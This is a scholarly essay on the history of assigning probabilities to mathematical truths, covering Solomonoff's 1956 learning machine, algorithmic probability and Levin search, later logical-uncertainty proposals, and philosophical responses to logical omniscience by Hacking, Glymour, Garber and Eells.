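The detailed rules at the end of Solomonoff's description don't use these probabilities. When two patterns conflict, the machine follows the one that has applied to more blanks. If they are tied, it follows the one with the higher count, and if they are still tied, it makes no prediction. If the two patterns in the example had applied to equally many blanks, the machine would have answered "1".

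### Twenty problems, worked by hand

Solomonoff traced the machine's behaviour through twenty problems, five of them complete examples and fifteen with a blank to fill. The machine starts with only single symbols. After one worked copying problem, it fills its first blank correctly. On the next problem, two patterns give different answers, and Solomonoff scores them equally on both tests, so the machine makes no prediction. It gets the next two copying problems right.

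Four worked examples of negation come next. They contradict every two-symbol pattern that had been useful, so the machine has to start again with three-symbol patterns. These include the sign, so the machine can now have rules for both copying and negation. In problem 12 the blank is two places away from the sign, and the machine gets it right by stretching a structure that worked before.

By problem 15 the machine has found a shortcut. Solomonoff wanted it to connect the sign ~ with swapping 0s and 1s, but it uses the next column instead. If that column has a 0 with a 1 below it, the machine predicts a 0 below the neighbouring 1. This gives the right answer without using the sign, and Solomonoff remarked that the machine has its own idea of which method is simplest.

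The shortcut leads to an error two problems later, when a new operation appears. The sign ⊕ stands for the Boolean sum, which is 1 if either digit above is 1 and 0 if both are 0. The machine is given the row 11001, the row 01100 below it, and the incomplete answer 111?1 below that. The blank is below two 0s, so it should be 0. The machine answers 1, because an earlier negation problem had two adjacent 0s with two 1s below them. Solomonoff records the answer without noting that it is wrong, although the next problem contains a column in which 0 and 0 give 0. The machine gets the last three problems right. In all, the patterns and answers he lists are correct for thirteen of the fifteen blanks, with one wrong answer and one abstention.

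Solomonoff thought the machine could also learn ordinary binary addition if the examples included a line for the carried digits. Without that line, he was not sure that its methods for making patterns were good enough. His list of thirteen future problems starts with subtraction, and theorem proving is eleventh, after differential equations. He expected that machines with a fuller set of methods would "ultimately be able to prove theorems", play good chess and answer questions in English. To prepare for this, he planned a richer language in which patterns could contain sets, and sets of sets, so that the machine could represent a concept such as "integer". He did not work out how the machine would find a proof, or how it would judge whether an unproved conjecture was likely to be true.

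### What the machine did not know

Mathematics determines the missing digit in the negation problem: the opposite of 1 is 0, and no experiment could show otherwise. In that sense, 7/16 is a probability for a mathematical truth. A reasoner who knew all of mathematics and the meaning of the sign would have given that truth probability 1.

Solomonoff's machine is not told what the sign means. It has to infer the meaning from worked problems, as a child might with a teacher's new symbol. Its uncertainty is mostly empirical, because each problem is an observation of how the teacher uses the sign. A person who wonders about the 87,653rd digit of π, by contrast, knows exactly what π is but has not done the calculation.

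The search for patterns involves some logical uncertainty. The arrays in the machine's memory determine which patterns are consistent with them, but the machine can identify those patterns only by constructing each one and checking it against every array. The prior utility is a guess made before that check. A longer search could therefore change a prediction without any new example, just as Good's chess player changed an estimate after ten minutes of thought. The simplified machine makes little use of longer searches because it stops as soon as it has a prediction. In one of the comments on the manuscript, a reader objects to stopping there.

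The machine gives complete trust to a pattern with no rival, even after a single example. Its consistency rule also makes it fragile. Solomonoff noted that one mistake in the training examples could destroy much of its ability to predict, since a false counterexample permanently removes a correct rule. He planned a later version that would answer every problem with a probability for each possible digit and would survive occasional errors. That version would have been closer to a theory of credences than the machine he described in detail.

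### Faults that Solomonoff found later

Solomonoff went on annotating the manuscript for decades. In a note at the front, he mentions "very important difficulties" with the model, and in August 1980 he added that, as far as he could remember, they had to do with how the machine evaluates utilities. In another note, he asks whether the machine ever uses the counts. It does, but only to break ties. In a third, he suggests that when two patterns conflict, the machine should compare their utilities, which the original rules ignore in that case.

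Comparing utilities would let the machine use its experience with related patterns when deciding. But since a utility measures how often a pattern applies, the machine would still tend to choose a common pattern over a correct one. In the negation problem, the copying rule without a sign applies to far more blanks than the rule for ~ does, so the machine would probably choose it again.

At Solomonoff's first Dartmouth talk, on July 10, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested simulating the machine by hand, and McCarthy worried about how long some of the searches would take. Grace Solomonoff also reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers, was happy to add special-purpose mechanisms wherever they helped. Ray Solomonoff strongly opposed this because he wanted a single general method.

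### McCarthy and the computer in the old house

In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, McCarthy considers a mathematical problem well defined if a mechanical test can confirm any correct solution in a finite number of steps. Solving the problem means inverting the test, which is done by finding an input p that makes a given machine M print a desired output s. For example, if M is a program that checks a proof and prints the sentence proved, then proving a conjecture means finding an input that makes M print that conjecture.

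A simple search will find such an input if one exists. It runs M on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, and so on, so that a computation that never ends doesn't hold up the others. If no input works, the search goes on forever without any sign that it has failed. It is also too slow to be practical. McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in some order.

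Solomonoff asked how this scheme could include predicting what comes next in a long sequence of symbols that describes events in the world. McCarthy answered the next day with a story, which the Foresight Institute's *Ray Solomonoff 1926 2009* quotes from Solomonoff's account. McCarthy asked him to imagine that they were exploring an old house and found a computer printing this sequence. If it had printed everything seen so far and was about to print the next symbol, wouldn't Solomonoff bet that it would be correct?

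In the story, one predicts by solving an inversion problem, which means finding a program that prints the data so far and letting it keep running. But many programs print the same data. After printing 1, 0, 1, 0, one program may keep alternating while another prints only 1s. Both pass McCarthy's test, which gives no reason to prefer either. In 1960 Solomonoff addressed this problem by weighting each such program according to its length.

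Accounts differ on how far the two men got that summer. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, present the question as Solomonoff's example of a problem that cannot be put in McCarthy's form, and say that the idea then got stuck. According to Grace Solomonoff, Ray Solomonoff wrote a long note on it at the time, dated July 23, in which he said "This idea may, indeed, work." Both accounts can be right, since the idea may have been promising but still lacked a way to choose among programs. Prediction also seems to be one of the exceptions McCarthy allowed for. His paper ends by saying that a worthwhile problem is not well defined if it has better and worse answers and no way to tell in reasonable time whether an answer can be improved.

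### What was new in 1956

History of Information's *Solomonoff Publishes the First Paper on Machine Learning* uses that description for the short version of the report, which appeared in 1957 in the convention record of the Institute of Radio Engineers. Gács and Vitányi note that this version already stressed training sequences and the use of old solutions in harder problems. The claim to be first is too broad, because Arthur Samuel was working on a checkers program that learned, and discussed it at Dartmouth. In her notes on the 1956 text, Grace Solomonoff more carefully calls it the first known full report of a general machine learning system, as opposed to a program for one application.

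Neither claim is about probabilities for mathematical statements. Pólya's first paper on the subject appeared in 1941, fifteen years before Dartmouth, and Good's weaker rule of coherence appeared in 1950. Solomonoff's report does not address logical omniscience, and it provides neither a coherent set of credences nor a way to assign a probability to a conjecture. The 9/16 comes from an example that breaks the machine's own rules, and the detailed procedure does not use such numbers. On this evidence, Solomonoff did not originate Bayesian credences over mathematical truths.

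Solomonoff contributed a procedure. He specified, in almost enough detail to program, how a machine could form general rules about arithmetic, rank them before testing, discard those that failed and build new ones from the rest. Pólya described how mathematicians guess but doubted that any machine could do the same, and Good's rule does not explain where the guesses come from. The report's influence also came from this procedure. Minsky said that Solomonoff's symbolic approach completely replaced his own earlier work on neural networks.

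Solomonoff later treated proof and prediction as separate kinds of problem. In a 2002 abstract in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he classed theorem proving as a problem of inverting functions, as McCarthy had proposed, and inductive inference as a problem of finding the best answer in a limited time. He used "probability" there for the estimate from the best model one can find in the time available. This is close to Good's dynamic probability, since more time to search can change the estimate without any new data.

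## Algorithmic probability and the search for proofs, 1960 to 1986

McCarthy's story of the computer in the old house gave no way to choose among the many programs that print the same data. In a November 1960 report, and at more length in a 1964 paper, Solomonoff proposed treating the computer's instructions as if they came from coin tosses. A particular sequence of ten coin tosses comes up one time in 1,024, and a particular sequence of twenty about one time in a million, so a short program is far more likely to turn up than a long one. The algorithmic probability of a string is the probability that a universal computer (one that can imitate any other, given suitable instructions) prints that string when it reads random bits.

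### Adding up the programs

Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, defines the probability of a string x as

P_M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of s)

Here M is the chosen computer, and the sum runs over the minimal programs s whose output begins with x. A program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it makes M print x. Suppose M prints x after reading 101. It also does so after reading 1010 or 1011, but the sum leaves these out because the probability of tossing 101 already includes them. No minimal program is the beginning of another, so a run of tosses can start with at most one of them, and we can add their probabilities.

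The prediction for the next bit is a ratio, where x1 means x followed by a 1:

Pr(next bit is 1) = P_M(x1) / (P_M(x0) + P_M(x1))

The denominator is smaller than P_M(x), because some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else.

Solomonoff illustrates the sum with a puzzle from an intelligence test. Three pairs of figures each show a shape followed by the same shape upside down. The fourth pair could be a new shape followed by either its inversion or an unchanged copy. Suppose the four pairs together have descriptions of 100, 103, 103 and 105 bits if the last pair ends with the inversion, and descriptions of 105, 107 and 108 bits if it ends with the copy, which needs a second rule. The totals are about 1.281 × 2^(−100) and 0.043 × 2^(−100), so the inversion is 29.8 times as probable as the copy. If those are the only two options, its probability is about 97%. The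 100-bit description supplies 78% of the inversion's total, which is why people often approximate P_M by the shortest program alone.

These numbers depend on M. If another universal computer needs 100 extra bits of instructions to imitate M, its probability for a given string could be lower by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Solomonoff argued that the choice of computer makes little difference when there is plenty of data. But in a 2003 abstract, included in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he wrote that good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each kind of problem, which implies that the choice matters in practice.

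### The error bound

The main reason to take P_M seriously is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose a source produces bits at random, and M can compute the true probability of each next bit using a program b bits long. Then the expected sum of the squared differences between Solomonoff's predictions and the true probabilities, over the infinite sequence, is less than b × ln √2, or about 0.347b.

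For b = 1000, the total is below about 347. A predictor that was always off by 0.1 would add 0.01 at each step and pass 347 after about 34,700 predictions, so the errors of Solomonoff's method must eventually shrink toward zero. With conventional statistical methods, the total grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of predictions. Solomonoff notes that the two cases aren't quite comparable, because the usual statistical models have parameters with infinitely many digits, which no finite program can describe.

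The bound holds because the mixture includes the source's own program, with weight 2^(−b). P_M(x) is therefore at least 2^(−b) times the probability that the source gives to x. This property is called dominance. P_M has it for every computable source, so one universal distribution can replace any computable prior with almost the same predictions, as Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning*. Vitányi adds that nobody can compute this distribution. The theorem also gives no time by which the errors will have occurred, and anyone who doesn't know the source doesn't know b.

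### Why nobody can compute the prior

Computing P_M(x1) exactly would require knowing which programs will ever print x1. No general method can determine whether a program that has printed x and nothing since will later print a 1. But one can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−length) whenever another one prints x1. The total never decreases, and it approaches the true value from below.

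The ratio used for prediction is harder to approximate. Suppose that after a day the programs found so far contribute 0.010 to P_M(x1) and 0.002 to P_M(x0), which puts the probability of a 1 at 0.83. Then a five-bit program that has been running without output prints x0. This adds 1/32 to P_M(x0), and the probability of a 1 drops to 0.23. The ratio is only computably approximable, meaning that the estimates eventually converge to it, but there is no way to tell when they are close.

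No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, in the sense that its probabilities for the correct next bits approach 1. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made against Carnap in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives 1/2 or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor's probability for the correct next bit never rises above 1/2.

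Solomonoff accepted that his theory was incomputable. In *Main Points of Algorithmic Probability* (1985), he wrote that any method able to discover every regularity must be incomputable, and that the error of a computable approximation is necessarily unknown. He still considered the theory useful in practice, because its user can always work out from it which computations to do next to try to improve an estimate, though never how much the estimate has improved.

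### Proofs as strings that a checker accepts

In his 1986 paper, Solomonoff applied these ideas to mathematics by treating the search for a proof as one of McCarthy's inversion problems, in which the solver looks for a string that a proof-checking program accepts. He assumed that the solver has a list of candidate strings, each with a probability p of being a solution and a time t needed to generate and test it, and asked in what order the solver should try them.

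Solomonoff started with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize, the bets are independent, and a customer can make each one only once. His Theorem I is that always choosing the bet with the highest ratio of winning probability to cost minimises the expected spending before a win. Suppose bet A costs $10 and wins half the time, while bet B costs $1 and wins a fifth of the time. Starting with A costs 10 + 0.5 × 1 = $10.50 on average, and starting with B costs 1 + 0.8 × 10 = $9. The same comparison works for any two neighbouring bets in a list, so swapping neighbours until the highest ratios come first gives the cheapest order. With time in place of money, the solver should try candidates in decreasing order of p/t, where p is the probability that a candidate works and t is the time needed to test it.

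Because t is usually unknown in advance, Solomonoff's search sets a small limit T, tests every candidate for which t/p is below T, and doubles T if none works. By Theorem II, if a solution has probability p and testing time t, the search finds it in less than 2t/p.

If the search pauses unfinished candidates and resumes them in the next round, then by the end of the round with limit T, each candidate has used at most its probability times T. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so all the candidates together have used at most T. The search succeeds in the first round whose limit exceeds t/p. Because the limits double, that limit is at most 2t/p, and so is the total search time. If the search instead restarts every candidate in each round, the worst case is about twice as long.

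Suppose a proof has a prior probability p of 2^(−20), about one in a million, and takes a time t of one millisecond to generate and test. Then t/p is about 1,049 seconds, and the search finds the proof within about 35 minutes, or 70 minutes with restarts. A proof that is just as quick to check but has a prior of 2^(−30) could take 25 days.

According to Theorem III, this search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method, provided that the probabilities already include everything the solver knows about the problem and that the solver can learn testing times only by experiment. Solomonoff warned against reading this as a solution to most of artificial intelligence, because someone still has to put the knowledge into the probabilities, a job he compared to turning a human expert's skill into a set of rules.

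### Levin's version

Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, had published a similar method in 1973. It assumes nothing about what the solver knows. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter 2002) describes the method as running all programs in parallel, giving a program of length l a fraction 2^(−l) of the time, and checking whatever they print. If some program of length l can find proofs, Levin's search finds them too, in at most 2^l times the time it takes to run that program and check its output. This factor, about 10^30 for a 100-bit program, stays the same however hard the theorems get, so computer scientists call the search optimal up to a constant.

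In *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin recalls that Kolmogorov thought the result too abstract and straightforward to publish, and supported submitting it only if Levin included his work on problems to which all other search problems reduce. Levin was in trouble with the Soviet authorities at the time and feared a ban on publishing. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) points out that the paper states the theorem without any indication of the method.

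Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, ranks candidates by the length of the shortest fast program for them plus the logarithm of its running time. This is the same order as Solomonoff's if p is 2^(−length), because log₂(t/p) is then the length plus log₂ t. Ranking this way differs from trying short proofs first, since a short proof may be much harder to find than a long one. Every wasted bit in the programming language doubles the search time. Levin suspects that this constant factor need not be huge, because human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet proved Fermat's last theorem, but he calls this just a feeling. It is an open question whether a search method exists that nobody could speed up tenfold.

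### Learning the probabilities from solved problems

To make the constant small, Solomonoff let the machine learn from experience, as his 1956 machine for learning arithmetic was meant to do. One of his examples starts with lines such as "35, 41, + : 76", and the machine has to find a rule that produces the number after the colon. It builds rules from seven symbols. R1, R2 and R3 stand for the three items before the colon, and Add, Sub, Mul and Div stand for operations.

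At first every symbol has probability 1/7, so the rule "R1, R2, Add" has probability 1/343, which is 191 times the probability of writing out 76 as an arbitrary 16-bit number. After many examples, R1 nearly always comes first and R2 second, so the probability of the rule rises to around 1/7. The machine can then learn that the operation in the rule matches the sign in the problem, which raises the probability close to 1. Together these changes reduce t/p, and with it the guaranteed search time, by a factor of almost 343.

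After solving a problem, the machine would spend about as much time as it had spent solving it looking for a shorter joint description of its old knowledge and the new solution. Solomonoff reported that very little of this system existed as software, apart from a program that compressed text. In 2002 he still described Levin's search on its own as practical only for very small problems, because its running time grows exponentially with problem size.

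### A probable proof and a probable theorem

The p in this search is the probability that a particular string is a valid proof. It is not a credence in the theorem, and adding up the p's does not produce one. Suppose someone gives the machine Goldbach's conjecture as one problem and its negation as another. The machine lists candidate proofs for each, and the probabilities in each list may add up to nearly 1. But if arithmetic is consistent, at least one list contains no valid proof.

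The search works anyway because it needs only the order of the candidates. Dividing every p by a thousand would leave the order unchanged, although the guarantee in Theorem II would become a thousand times weaker. To turn the list into a credence, the machine would need the probability that no candidate works and an estimate of how often true statements lack proofs. Solomonoff's paper provides neither. Without them, a failed search can't determine how far to lower one's credence in the conjecture. It shows only that no candidate with a small t/p is a proof.

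### The far digits of π

The other way to apply algorithmic probability to mathematics is through prediction, by writing a series of mathematical facts as a string of bits and asking for the probability of the next bit. The digits of π illustrate a problem with this approach.

Suppose a program of 1,000 bits makes M print π in binary. Then P_M gives every opening stretch of π a probability of at least 2^(−1000). This probability is at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor gives to each correct bit in turn. The product at least halves each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

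The probability the predictor assigns to the first n bits of π can only fall as n grows, but it never falls below 2^(−1000), so it must level off. Once it has nearly leveled off, the predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to all the remaining bits of π together, including those that determine the 10^100th decimal digit.

So P_M represents uncertainty about which program is producing the data, but not about what a given program prints. In the example of the onlooker and the computer, it covers uncertainty about the hidden coin but not about the unfinished calculation. This is a strength in a theory of prediction, but it leaves out the problem that a theory of logical uncertainty has to solve, because it assumes the ideal predictor has already run every program to the end.

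A natural fix is to limit the programs' running time. If no fast program can predict the 10^100th digit better than chance, a mixture of fast programs should give each possibility about 1/10. Garrabrant tried a version of this in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015). To answer a hard question quickly, his algorithm picks programs at random, favouring short ones, until one quickly gives the right answers to all the earlier questions that a slow, reliable program has had time to settle. It then uses the chosen program's answer to the hard question.

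The test was a set of questions about the first digits of numbers too large to compute. By Benford's law, which describes the leading digits of many kinds of numbers, about 30% of them should begin with a 1. Garrabrant concluded that the algorithm probably fails, for a reason that surprised him. Suppose an early question is whether both or neither of two such numbers, A and B, begin with a 1. The right probability is 0.30² + 0.70², or about 0.58. Later, with more time, a program can compute that B begins with a 1, and the next question is whether A does. If the program's early answer was wrong, it is ruled out whatever it answers now, so it does best to answer as if the early answer was right. Programs that do this will answer that A begins with a 1 about 58% of the time, rather than 30%.

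In a discussion below the post, Garrabrant agreed that programs could avoid this by skewing their early guesses instead, but then the probabilities for the early questions would be wrong. He did not have a complete proof of the failure. It seems to come from scoring each program on its whole record, which gives a program a better score if it keeps to an old guess.

### Feeding the prior with theorems

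Another proposal does not involve predicting bits in order. It uses a numbered list of all the sentences of arithmetic and a string whose Nth bit is 1 if the Nth sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A program searches through the proofs in Peano arithmetic, and each time a proof settles a sentence, the universal prior is conditioned on the corresponding bit. The updated probabilities of the other bits serve as credences in the sentences still unsettled. Abram Demski described this as the obvious approach in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) and rejected it. The forum writer cousin_it revived it in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (2018), expecting the prior to find shortcuts to theorems far faster than the proof search did.

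Demski's first objection was that nothing in the prior connects the bits with logic. Even after conditioning on a sentence, the prior still gives some probability to its negation, and nothing makes it give probability 1 to the sentence's consequences. The programs in the mixture also have to print their bits in order, but a search for proofs finds theorems in no particular order. A program can't print bit 41 until it has decided on bit 40, so if it searches for a proof or disproof of sentence 40 and Peano arithmetic has neither, it never reaches bit 41.

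Demski considered letting programs print pairs of a position and a bit, in any order. A program might then print a 1 for position 40 and later print a 0 for it. One could keep the earlier value, throw the program out, or keep the latest value. Each rule allows at least as many patterns as the one before. But no program can even approximate the prior that results from keeping the latest value, and none of the three rules makes the bits obey logic.

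The retraction in the title of cousin_it's post followed a comment by Vanessa Kosoy, who pointed out that nobody had proved that the prior learns every computable relation between bits. The known result covered regular patterns that a predictor sees in sequence. It did not show that if bit 40 always equals bit 90, the prior gives both the same probability in advance. cousin_it then found a simple prior that fails in a similar way, which gives probability 1/2 to "the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are random" and 1/2 to the reverse. When all the observed bits are 0, its credence that every even bit is 0 swings between 1/3 and 1/2 forever instead of approaching 1, because both hypotheses fit the data equally well.

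That example is not the universal prior, and cousin_it doubted that the universal prior would fail so badly. Wei Dai's objection applies to the universal prior directly. A short program could search all proofs up to some length, such as 10^100, print the right bit for every sentence this settles, and toss a coin for the rest. It would agree with every theorem anyone will ever condition on, and few programs as short would do as well. Conditioning would therefore leave almost all the weight on programs like this one. The resulting credences would be near 0 or 1 for sentences with a proof or disproof of feasible length, and 1/2 for the rest. This is the same omniscience as in the case of π.

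The coin tosses work poorly for sentences that Peano arithmetic can't decide, such as the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Separate tosses for that statement and its negation could make both true. cousin_it was content to ignore these sentences and called many of them "basically hallucinations".

They also cause trouble for the other credences. The universal prior must give zero probability to the set of all strings that answer every arithmetical question consistently with the axioms, because otherwise a program that tossed coins would have a positive chance of producing such a string, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the probability of a growing list of axioms must therefore shrink to zero, and that conditional probabilities calculated from these shrinking numbers may be unreliable. The error bound does not rule this out, because it applies only to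 sources that a program can describe. The logical inductors that Garrabrant and colleagues defined in 2016 do give such complete sets of answers positive probability, and they dominate the universal prior.

### Sterkenburg's criticism

Defenders of algorithmic probability can accept all this and still keep P_M as an ideal. In 1997 Solomonoff called it a kind of "gold standard" and maintained that its approximations should be judged only by whether they work. Sterkenburg doubts that the standard gives any guidance, even for ordinary prediction.

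Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff and Levin admit anything that programs can approximate from below, a class that contains a member dominating all the others. Sterkenburg shows that this avoids Putnam's argument only for the probabilities of whole strings. The predictions are ratios of these probabilities, and no program can approximate the ratios from below. Anyone who uses them has to stop calculating at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and there are computable sequences it will never learn. If no program could make that decision, nobody could have carried out the method.

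Sterkenburg adds that for any computable method, however bad, one can design a universal computer on which the method counts as a finite approximation to P_M. A defender can reply that this computer is contrived, and that one should fix a natural machine beforehand. That seems a fair reply, but then the method's justification depends on the argument for that machine. Sterkenburg regards this as an argument for particular assumptions about the data, which every learning method needs anyway. He also argues that the theorem doesn't show that a preference for short programs makes the predictions good. The guarantee comes from dominating every computable source, and one can define the same class of priors without giving equal weight to programs of equal length.

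He also reports a dilemma that Neth raised in 2023. Defenders respond to worries about incomputability by pointing to computable approximations, and they respond to worries about the choice of universal computer by saying that the predictions of different computers converge in the long run. But the convergence theorem holds for the incomputable ideals, and two approximations may disagree forever.

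The gap between the ideal and its approximations matters even more for mathematical claims. Given enough earlier digits of π, the ideal credence in the correct 10^100th digit is nearly 1. A reasoner with an hour of computing time needs a different credence, and no theorem about the ideal determines what it should be.

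## How philosophers relaxed logical omniscience, 1967 onwards

A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to fully obey the laws of probability, even if computing it costs more than the prize. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave Bayesian decision-making a set of axioms, raised this problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He asked whether anyone could improve the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected the attempt would end in paradox but could not prove it.

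Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $1. A guess is worth 10 cents on average and a computed answer is worth $1, so the computation is worth up to 90 cents. Someone who would have to pay $2 for computer time should guess. The standard theory cannot represent this calculation, because its reasoner already assigns probability 1 to the right digit and so would pay nothing to compute it. To weigh the price of computation against its benefit, a theory must let people be unsure of the digit.

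### Hacking's personal possibility

Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year. One can state the laws of probability in terms of logical possibility: a sentence has credence 1 if its negation is not possible, and if two sentences are not possible together, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. Hacking replaced logical possibility with personal possibility, where a sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false.

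For someone who hasn't computed the digit, each of the ten values is personally possible, but no two of them are possible together, so the ten credences must add up to 1. A credence of 0.10 for each is acceptable. If the person then computes the digit and gets a 7, the other nine values stop being possible and their credences drop to 0. The person can also work out beforehand that the computation is worth 90 cents. That estimate takes thought too, and Hacking gives no rule for how much thought to spend on it.

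Good's earlier rule was unclear about what counts as noticing a logical connection. Hacking took a very permissive view, on which someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know the rule for combining the two, yet not know q because they have never put them together.

Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, objects that Hacking's theory requires too little of people. In Hacking's revised Dutch book test, the bookie knows no more than the bettor about logic or the world. If the bettor hasn't noticed a conflict between two of their prices, the bookie hasn't either and can't exploit it. So someone who prices a claim at 0.75 and its negation at 0.30 passes the test as long as they don't add the two numbers. The theory therefore excuses a failure to do simple addition as well as an inability to compute a remote digit of π.

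### Glymour's problem of old evidence

In his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*, Clark Glymour showed that logical omniscience causes trouble even in a theory of empirical reasoning, where many philosophers had accepted it as a harmless idealisation. His examples included Einstein's argument from the long-known shift in Mercury's orbit, Copernicus's from observations made over thousands of years, and Newton's from laws that Kepler had already established.

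Let H be the new theory and E the old evidence. If everyone already knows E, then Pr(E) = 1, and Pr(E | H) is also 1. Bayes' theorem gives

Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E) = 1 × Pr(H) / 1 = Pr(H)

The evidence makes no difference to the theory, however striking the agreement between them.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, distinguishes two questions about old evidence. A historian wants to know how thinking about old data could have raised Einstein's credence in general relativity in 1915. A physics student may want to know why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for the theory today, even though it no longer changes anyone's mind.

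One natural answer to the student is that the evidence E would raise our credence in the theory if we did not already know E. But it is hard to say what we would believe in that case. Glymour pointed out that without E, nobody might have thought of the theory. Eells adds that knowing E may once have saved the person's life, in which case they would now be dead and have no credences if they had doubted it. One can instead delete only E from a list of the person's beliefs, but the remaining beliefs may still imply it. Sprenger reviews these proposals in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015) and concludes that even when everyone agrees that E supports a theory, the imagined credences are too indefinite to show whether the support is strong or weak.

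Another proposal, by David Christensen, is to measure E's support for H by subtracting Pr(H | not-E) from Pr(H | E), instead of subtracting Pr(H). If H has credence 0.2 and entails E, which has credence 0.99, learning E for certain would raise the credence in H only to about 0.202. But H would be impossible if E were false, so Christensen's measure is about 0.202 − 0, a hundred times the increase. The measure works only while there is some doubt about E, because calculating Pr(H | not-E) requires dividing by zero when Pr(E) is 1.

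Eells prefers to count E as evidence for H if learning E raised the person's credence in H at some time in the past. That makes the order of discovery matter. In one of Eells's examples, the credence in H starts at 0.5. Learning E alone would raise it to 0.7, learning F alone would raise it to 0.9, and learning both would leave it at 0.8. Someone who learns E first counts it as evidence for H, while someone who already knows F counts it as evidence against H. Brian Skyrms suggested comparing the credence based on all the evidence with the credence based on everything except E. E then counts against H in either order, since 0.8 is less than 0.9.

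None of this answers the historian, because Einstein's confidence actually rose when he did the calculation.

### Garber's unanalysed sentence

Garber's solution is to treat "H entails E" as one more sentence about which a person can be uncertain. He distinguishes two pictures of what a Bayesian theory is for. On the global picture, it describes a scientific robot whose language can express every possible hypothesis and all of mathematics. The robot must be certain of every logical truth, because the possible states of the world are the logically possible ones. On the local picture, which Garber recommends, the theory is more like a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters the few sentences that matter to the problem and their credences in them.

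The calculator treats these sentences as indivisible units and combines them with *and*, *or* and *not*. Its possible states are all the ways of marking the basic sentences true or false. If "H entails E" is a basic sentence, it is true in some states and false in others, so a credence of 0.3 in it can't lead to a loss in every state, even if H really does entail E. Garber keeps the Dutch book test but changes the states in which a bettor must lose to fail it.

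So far "H entails E" is only a label, and it could just as well mean that it is raining. Garber adds a constraint to give it some of the meaning of entailment:

Pr(A and B and "A entails B") = Pr(A and "A entails B")

Anyone sure of A and of the entailment must therefore also be sure of B, an inference logicians call modus ponens. Garber proves that a reasoner can satisfy the constraint everywhere and have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every entailment sentence except those in which a tautology supposedly entails a contradiction, which must have credence 0.

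The method also applies to the digits of π. If a person is certain of A, the axioms needed to compute the 87,653rd digit, the constraint makes their credence in "A entails that the digit is a 7" no greater than their credence in "the digit is a 7". Both credences may be 0.10. Garber's method requires certainty only about tautologies, so, as with any such rule, whoever enters the sentences has to add that the digit has only one value.

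### From 0.2 to 0.5 without a new observation

Suppose a physicist gives a new theory H a credence of 0.2 and is certain of E, the observed shift in Mercury's orbit. She hasn't done the calculation, but she thinks that H has a 0.6 chance of giving a definite answer about the shift, whether or not it is true. If H is true, its answer must be right. If H is false, she gives its answer one chance in four of being right, so the chance that a false theory entails E is 0.15. Her credences are:

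| What the calculation would show | H is true | H is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H entails E | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| H entails that E is false | 0 | 0.36 |
| H entails neither | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Garber's constraint requires the 0 in the second row, because a true theory can't entail something false. When she finishes the calculation and finds that H entails E, she conditions on the first row:

Pr(H | H entails E) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.12/0.24 = 0.5

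Her credence has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, although Pr(E) was 1 throughout. If the theory had turned out to entail the wrong shift, her credence would have dropped to 0. If it had entailed neither shift, her credence would have stayed at 0.08/0.40, or 0.2.

This is ordinary conditioning, and Garber thinks it is a clear improvement on Good's evolving probability. As Garber reads Good, someone who learns that H entails E should set Pr(E | H) to 1 and then make the rest of their credences as coherent as possible. They can do that by raising, lowering or keeping their credence in H. When E is old evidence, as it was for Einstein, Pr(E | H) is already 1, so Good's reasoner need not change any credences after finishing the calculation.

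Garber also wanted to treat ignorance of mathematics like ignorance of facts. He thought that not knowing the smallest prime above a million was no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress.

### Objections to Garber

Garber proves that discovering that H entails E can raise the credence in H. For any credences strictly between 0 and 1 in H and in the entailment, infinitely many sets of credences give this result, subject to mild conditions on H and E. He notes that the same method also produces sets of credences on which the discovery lowers the credence in H or leaves it unchanged. The discovery raises the credence exactly when the entailment is more probable if H is true than if H is false. In the example, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.15. Garber could not find a general description of the cases in which the first probability should be larger,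 and he gives an example in which one would not expect it to be, where H is an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and E is Kepler's laws.

Eells makes a more basic objection, that Garber requires too much logical knowledge in some places and too little in others. Garber's reasoner must be certain of every tautology in the local language, including ones far too long for anyone to read. Yet the reasoner may give "everything that is F is F" a credence of 0.4, because its truth depends on the word "everything" and the language therefore treats it as a basic sentence. A richer language that could analyse "everything" would not solve the problem, because it would have impossibly complicated logical truths of its own and would still leave out some simple ones.

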